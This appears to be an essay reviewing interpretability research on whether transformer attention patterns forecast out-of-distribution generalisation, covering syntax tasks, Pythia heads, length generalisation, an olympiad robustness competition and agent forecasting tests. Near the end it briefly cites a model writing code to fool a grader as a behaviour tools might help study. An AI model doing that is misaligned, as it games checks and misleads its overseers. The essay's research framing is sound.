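Of the 79 models, 53 (67%) are hierarchical, so predicting the hierarchical rule every time, without looking inside any model, would be right 53 times. Using the attention head to predict each model's rule would be right 57 times, a gain of four.

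The gain is small mainly because finding the head only raises the chance that a model is hierarchical from 67% to 76%. Not finding it is more informative, since only 8 of the 20 models without the head (40%) are hierarchical. The parenthesis classifiers showed the reverse, with a head that was strong evidence when present and weaker evidence when absent. But with only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure is wide, from about 19% to 64%.

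Li and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.76 for using the head to predict whether a model belongs to the hierarchical cluster on a map of the models' outputs. The counts in the table, which concern whether a model's accuracy exceeds 50%, would give only 0.66. Perhaps the head separates the clear cases better than the borderline ones.

The fairest comparison with the parenthesis task is the AUROC of 0.73 that hierarchical heads reached among classifiers with the same depth and weight decay. The 0.85 came from classifiers whose depth and weight decay varied. With those settings fixed, attention gives a similar result in both tasks, ranking a model that follows the hierarchical rule above one that doesn't about three times in four. The general attention statistics, which ignore grammar, scored 0.72 here, again close to the score for the head that researchers had deliberately chosen.

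The result does not depend on the exact thresholds. When Li and colleagues varied the attention cutoff from 0.025 to 0.40 and the required share of statements from 50% to 100%, models with the head always had higher mean OOD accuracy, usually by a significant margin. The sweep did not vary which layers were searched, which were always the first three.

Every model in this population has six layers, so the population also can't show how the forecast would change with depth. In the parenthesis task, two-layer models leaned more towards NESTED than shallower or deeper ones did. Li and colleagues point out that Shikhar Murty and colleagues found a similar peak at intermediate depth in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023). If question formation also has such a peak, the base rate would differ between depths, and the precision of 0.76 would apply only to six-layer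 models.

### A pattern with two possible meanings

ID statements can't show whether the head finds the main clause, as its name suggests, because the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in all of them. A head that attended to the first auxiliary in any statement would also meet the definition, and it would be useful to a model that follows the linear rule. This may be why 14 of the 26 models that are not hierarchical have a head that meets it.

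In question formation, both the training data and the attention pattern are ambiguous, because both rules pick out the word that the head attends to. It is therefore a little surprising that the head's attention predicts generalisation at all, and Li and colleagues do not explain why attention to this word should be more common in hierarchical models. The parenthesis task is less affected, because violation tokens also occur in its training strings.

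Linear models may more often find the first auxiliary in the last three layers, which the researchers did not examine. Alternatively, hierarchical models may concentrate their attention more sharply. Applying the same definition to the last three layers would test the first idea. Running the heads on a statement like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" would show which auxiliary each head attends to more, but a forecasting method is supposed to work without out-of-distribution statements.

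Ablation does not settle the question either. Li and colleagues disabled only the main-auxiliary heads in all 59 models that have them. Replacing each head's pattern with its average pattern raised mean OOD accuracy by 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.9). Forcing the heads to attend uniformly lowered it by 0.7 points (−2.0 to 0.4). All 59 models remained perfect on ID statements.

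These heads therefore do not measurably support or suppress the rule they predict. Only attention can carry the right auxiliary to the marker, so other heads may do this, possibly in the last three layers, or a flattened head may still pass on enough in its uniform average. Li and colleagues conclude that the contrast in the parenthesis task, where some heads seemed to work against the rule they predicted, proves that such cases exist but is not a general result.

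A head that can be interpreted in two ways also appeared in a language model trained on ordinary text. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used Pythia, a family of English language models with many publicly released training checkpoints. In the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, one head in the third layer directed an average of 0.76 of the ambiguous noun's attention to the word that settles its meaning.

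In all the original sentences, however, the word that settles the noun's meaning comes directly before it, as in "friendly lamb". When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", so it had simply been attending to the previous word, or nearly so. A second head in the same layer kept attending to "friendly". But neither head did much when a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat". In the model with 410 million parameters, several heads passed both tests.

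This is a useful warning to anyone who names a head after its behaviour on familiar inputs. It may also be mildly encouraging for larger models, if they have more heads whose patterns persist when the wording changes. Two models are too few to establish that. Rivière and Trott suggest that more parameters leave room for more abstract functions, but they call this explanation speculative.

They also compared attention with performance, but across checkpoints of one model rather than across separately trained models. To measure performance, they took the distances between a model's vectors for the same noun in two sentences and checked how well these matched people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. Changes in some heads' attention accounted for up to 77% of the variation in performance during training. But many things change as a model trains, and in the smallest Pythia, the logarithm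 of the number of training steps alone accounted for about 85%. Training time is a confound here, much as depth was for the parenthesis classifiers.

The ablations are better evidence that the heads matter. In the smallest model, disabling the two heads reduced performance more than disabling two other heads from the same layer. In the larger model, the effect was about 30 times smaller, and it disappeared in the layer whose vectors best match people's ratings. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's 384 heads overlap in what they do. If so, the pattern in one head could predict performance less well as models grow, even where the pattern itself is more robust.

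### When inputs are longer than in training

*Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) gives examples where what a head does on familiar inputs has very little bearing on unfamiliar ones, although Li and colleagues assume it has some. AttentionSpan, the benchmark in *Attend or Perish*, has five tasks, including addition and string reversal, that can be solved by a known algorithm. For each output token, the benchmark records which earlier tokens the algorithm needs, so researchers can check how much of a model's attention goes to them.

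In the value-assignment task, for example, the input gives values for some letters (B1 E0 D1 A1 C0) and then a string such as ABBEDACABCD. The model has to write each letter's value in order, giving 11101101101. To write the first digit, it has to look up the value of A.

Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned three models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and then changed the inputs, for instance by making them longer. They measured attention across the whole model with attention rollout, which averages the heads in each layer, adds a link from each position to itself, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. In two of the five tasks, they found significantly less attention on the needed tokens when a prediction was wrong.

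| Task and model | ID outputs entirely right | OOD outputs entirely right | OOD tokens right | Attention on needed tokens, right predictions | Attention on needed tokens, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, Llama-3.2 | 95.8% | 53.8% | 96.2% | 4.55% | 2.36% |
| Reversal, Qwen2.5 | 99.0% | 21.8% | 76.3% | 3.07% | 2.17% |
| Reversal, Gemma-3 | 96.9% | 6.0% | 37.6% | 3.97% | 2.30% |
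| Values, Llama-3.2 | 94.0% | 0.5% | 65.3% | 3.33% | 1.26% |
| Values, Qwen2.5 | 76.0% | 1.0% | 81.1% | 1.27% | 1.20% |
| Values, Gemma-3 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 5.04% | 4.91% |

Within each model, attention on the needed tokens is consistently higher for right predictions than for wrong ones, although the difference is tiny for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 in the value task. But the measure doesn't predict which model is more accurate. In the value task, Gemma-3 has the most attention on the needed tokens and gets the fewest tokens right, while Qwen2.5 has the least and gets the most right, so a developer who used this measure to choose among the three would have picked the least accurate. Even Gemma-3's wrong predictions come with more attention on the needed tokens than Llama-3.2's right ones. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

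These comparisons are between inputs and use attention on the OOD inputs, so they diagnose errors but don't predict them from attention on ID inputs. However, Spiegel and colleagues did use ID data to choose which heads to intervene on. They took the 10% of heads that attended most to the needed tokens on ID inputs, then increased those heads' attention to the needed tokens on longer inputs. This raised OOD accuracy by up to 90 percentage points for Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5.

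Attention on familiar inputs correctly identified heads that matter on unfamiliar ones, and the experiment is strong evidence that their attention causes many of the errors. But anyone who had seen only the familiar strings would have wrongly expected the model to succeed, because one head followed the correct diagonal for reversing a string at those lengths. On longer strings, its attention stayed sharp but jumped to a distant, irrelevant token.

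Spiegel and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models represent position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position, so the attention score between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. A model trained on short inputs never learns to handle larger distances.

Other positional patterns persist even when the input is random tokens. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend a fixed distance back, for example to the previous token. They ran 500 long texts through each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they found heads that gave, on average, at least 0.1 of their attention to the token at one particular distance, from zero to four tokens back. When they replaced the texts with random tokens, most of these heads kept more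 than half of their average attention at that distance, and many gave it as much attention as before or more.

These heads persist because their attention hardly depends on what the tokens are. Before RoPE rotates them, the queries or keys in such a head (often both) are nearly the same for every token. The score for position i drawing on position j then has the form

score(i, j) = Σₗ Aₗ cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ)

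where the frequencies θₗ are fixed by the design of RoPE, and the sizes Aₗ and offsets φₗ barely change from token to token. Only the distance i − j is left to make a difference. Suppose there are two terms of size 1, with frequencies 1 and 2 and offsets −1 and −2. The score is 0.12 for the current token, 2 for the previous one, 0.12 for the one before that and −1.07 for the next one back. Over these four tokens, softmax gives the previous one a weight of 0.74, whatever the text.

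A hierarchical head can't work like a positional head, because it has to treat the same closing parenthesis differently depending on what came before it. So the fact that positional heads persist gives little reason to expect other patterns to persist. Cheng and colleagues also kept the random sequences at 6,000 tokens, the same length as the texts, so they changed the content but not the distances. Spiegel and colleagues saw failures when the distances grew. Whether a pattern carries over may depend as much on what is unfamiliar about the input as on the head.

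### Finding the same head in another model

An attention pattern that persists can help predict how models generalise only if some models have it and others don't. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token heads through training in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds for each size. For each head, Trott averaged the attention that each token in a sentence gives to the token before it.

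The heads emerged at nearly the same point in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves for different seeds of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher values. Trott cites similar findings for other specialised components. Trott also cites studies in which such changes happen abruptly, including *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Angelica Chen and colleagues, on how language models acquire syntax.

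The location of the heads was much less regular. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in the third layer in some seeds and in the fourth in others. A rule such as "inspect head 2 in layer 3" would therefore fail on the next seed, even with the same architecture and training data. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they define their heads by what they attend to and accept them in any layer (or, for question formation, in any of the first three).

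Previous-token heads would be a poor predictor of differences between seeds because every seed develops them. Trott's study did not test what the heads contribute to the models' outputs or how the seeds handle unfamiliar inputs, so it does not show whether rarer patterns would predict better. But it suggests that the attention patterns researchers can most reliably find in a new model are the ones almost any model needs, and that these are the least likely to show which of two rules the model has learned.

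Li and colleagues acknowledge two further difficulties with larger models: they vary less from seed to seed, though they still vary, and single heads play a less distinct role in them. Researchers also rarely have the models they would need. Trott notes that developers do not release multiple seeds or training checkpoints for most language models.

Researchers with only one model can still predict particular errors. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, designed a "visual illusion" for a counting task, and it worked on a production model. They had a reason to expect the error, and the prediction could easily have failed. But it was about particular inputs, not about which of several rules the model would follow, and attention was only part of the evidence because they also did a causal analysis of the model. Precision and recall can't be estimated from one success, so researchers would have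 to write down many such predictions and count the failures.

### Predicting whether a right answer will hold up

A 2026 competition comes closer to measuring how well internal signals predict the behaviour of capable models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) asks participants to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will still solve it after changes such as new numbers or new wording. Štefánik and colleagues cite the parenthesis study and the AttentionSpan benchmark, which Štefánik also co-authored, as attempts to infer generalisation from attention.

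One of the organisers' baselines is a probe at the last token of the problem, and the other uses signals of the model's confidence while it reasons. Neither uses attention patterns. On a sample with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached 58.4% accuracy and the confidence signals reached 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

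*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), a report by one team of participants, casts doubt on the lower figure. The team found that 58.4% is the probe's accuracy at the best layer, and that its average over the model's layers is 50.1%. If the probe performed at chance on all 36 layers, with independent variation of about 4 points per layer, its best score would still typically be around 58%. When the team chose the layer using one part of the data and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 55.2%. Studies of attention carry the same risk, because a researcher who searches hundreds of heads may find one that correlates with a behaviour by chance.

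The team's own predictor uses a model's internal state, before the model starts to answer, to estimate how long the model would need to reason about a problem. It treats problems that need less reasoning as easier and therefore more robust. On 34 labelled cases the predictor was right 28 times, compared with 24 for a rule based only on the length of the problem's text and 18 for always giving the same answer for each model. These cases are not a clean test, because the team had used them to decide that easier should mean more robust. On the competition's hidden validation cases, the predictor was right on 10 of 14 in one track and 14 of 21 in the other, compared with 9 and 12 for always giving the same answer.

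The relationship also reversed on another set of problems. The difficulty estimate had an AUROC of 0.88 on the competition's problems but 0.35 on MATH, an easier collection, where harder problems tended to be more robust. Ishraq and colleagues trace most of the reversal to one type of rewriting, which decided most of the MATH labels and which the set's creators had applied more often to easy problems. They acknowledge that they chose the cases supporting this explanation after seeing the reversal. Still, it is an example of how a predictor can fail when something other than the model changes.

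The competition is less informative about how models differ than its design suggests. Whenever two of the four smaller models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed (20 pairs out of 20), so robustness depended almost entirely on the problem. A predictor can therefore do well just by recognising fragile problems, whereas Li and colleagues' forecasts have to distinguish one model's reasoning from another's.

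To test whether the signal they read has any effect, the team also pushed the internal state of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, along the direction that represents difficulty. The estimates from later layers changed, but the model reasoned for just as long. This resembles the result for the main-auxiliary heads, where a feature predicted behaviour but interfering with it made no difference. Ishraq and colleagues tried only one layer and one strength, so a larger push might have had an effect.

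### Reading activations or reading the transcript

The failure of internal tools in Karvonen and colleagues' forecasting test is more discouraging, because the researchers gave those tools a good chance of succeeding. In their CHIVE pipeline, an AI agent runs 5 to 15 prompt-editing experiments for each unexpected behaviour. In one case, misleading parameter names seemed to cause a coding error. If they did, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

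Some of the agents predicting the results could use one of three tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state, a natural-language autoencoder describes that state in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the state down into many separate features. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier exercises where investigators had to find out what someone had trained a model to do. Here the tools gave no advantage over the transcript for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predicting models.

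The agents used the tools' output. For the coding error, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. In other cases the output lacked the relevant information or misled the agent. It usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never showed whether one led to the other.

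Attention links one part of a text to another, which might make it better suited to this. For the coding error, researchers could measure how much attention goes from the faulty line to the parameter names, and test whether high values predict that renaming will help. None of the three tools uses attention patterns, so the result does not rule this out. But the experiments of 2019 tested nearly the same thing for single predictions, and their results give little reason for optimism.

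Karvonen and colleagues mention limits of their test. Most of the behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools might help more with complicated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. Anyone who can run the model can also check the answer directly, as with the parenthesis classifiers, but developers mostly want these tools for cases where no direct check exists.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, using measured results from thousands of earlier investigations. Both became substantially better at this, including in a setting absent from their training, predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer. Li and colleagues' random forest similarly learned from models whose OOD behaviour was already known. For language models of this size, nobody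 has yet directly compared a predictor given attention patterns with one given this kind of record of past behaviour.
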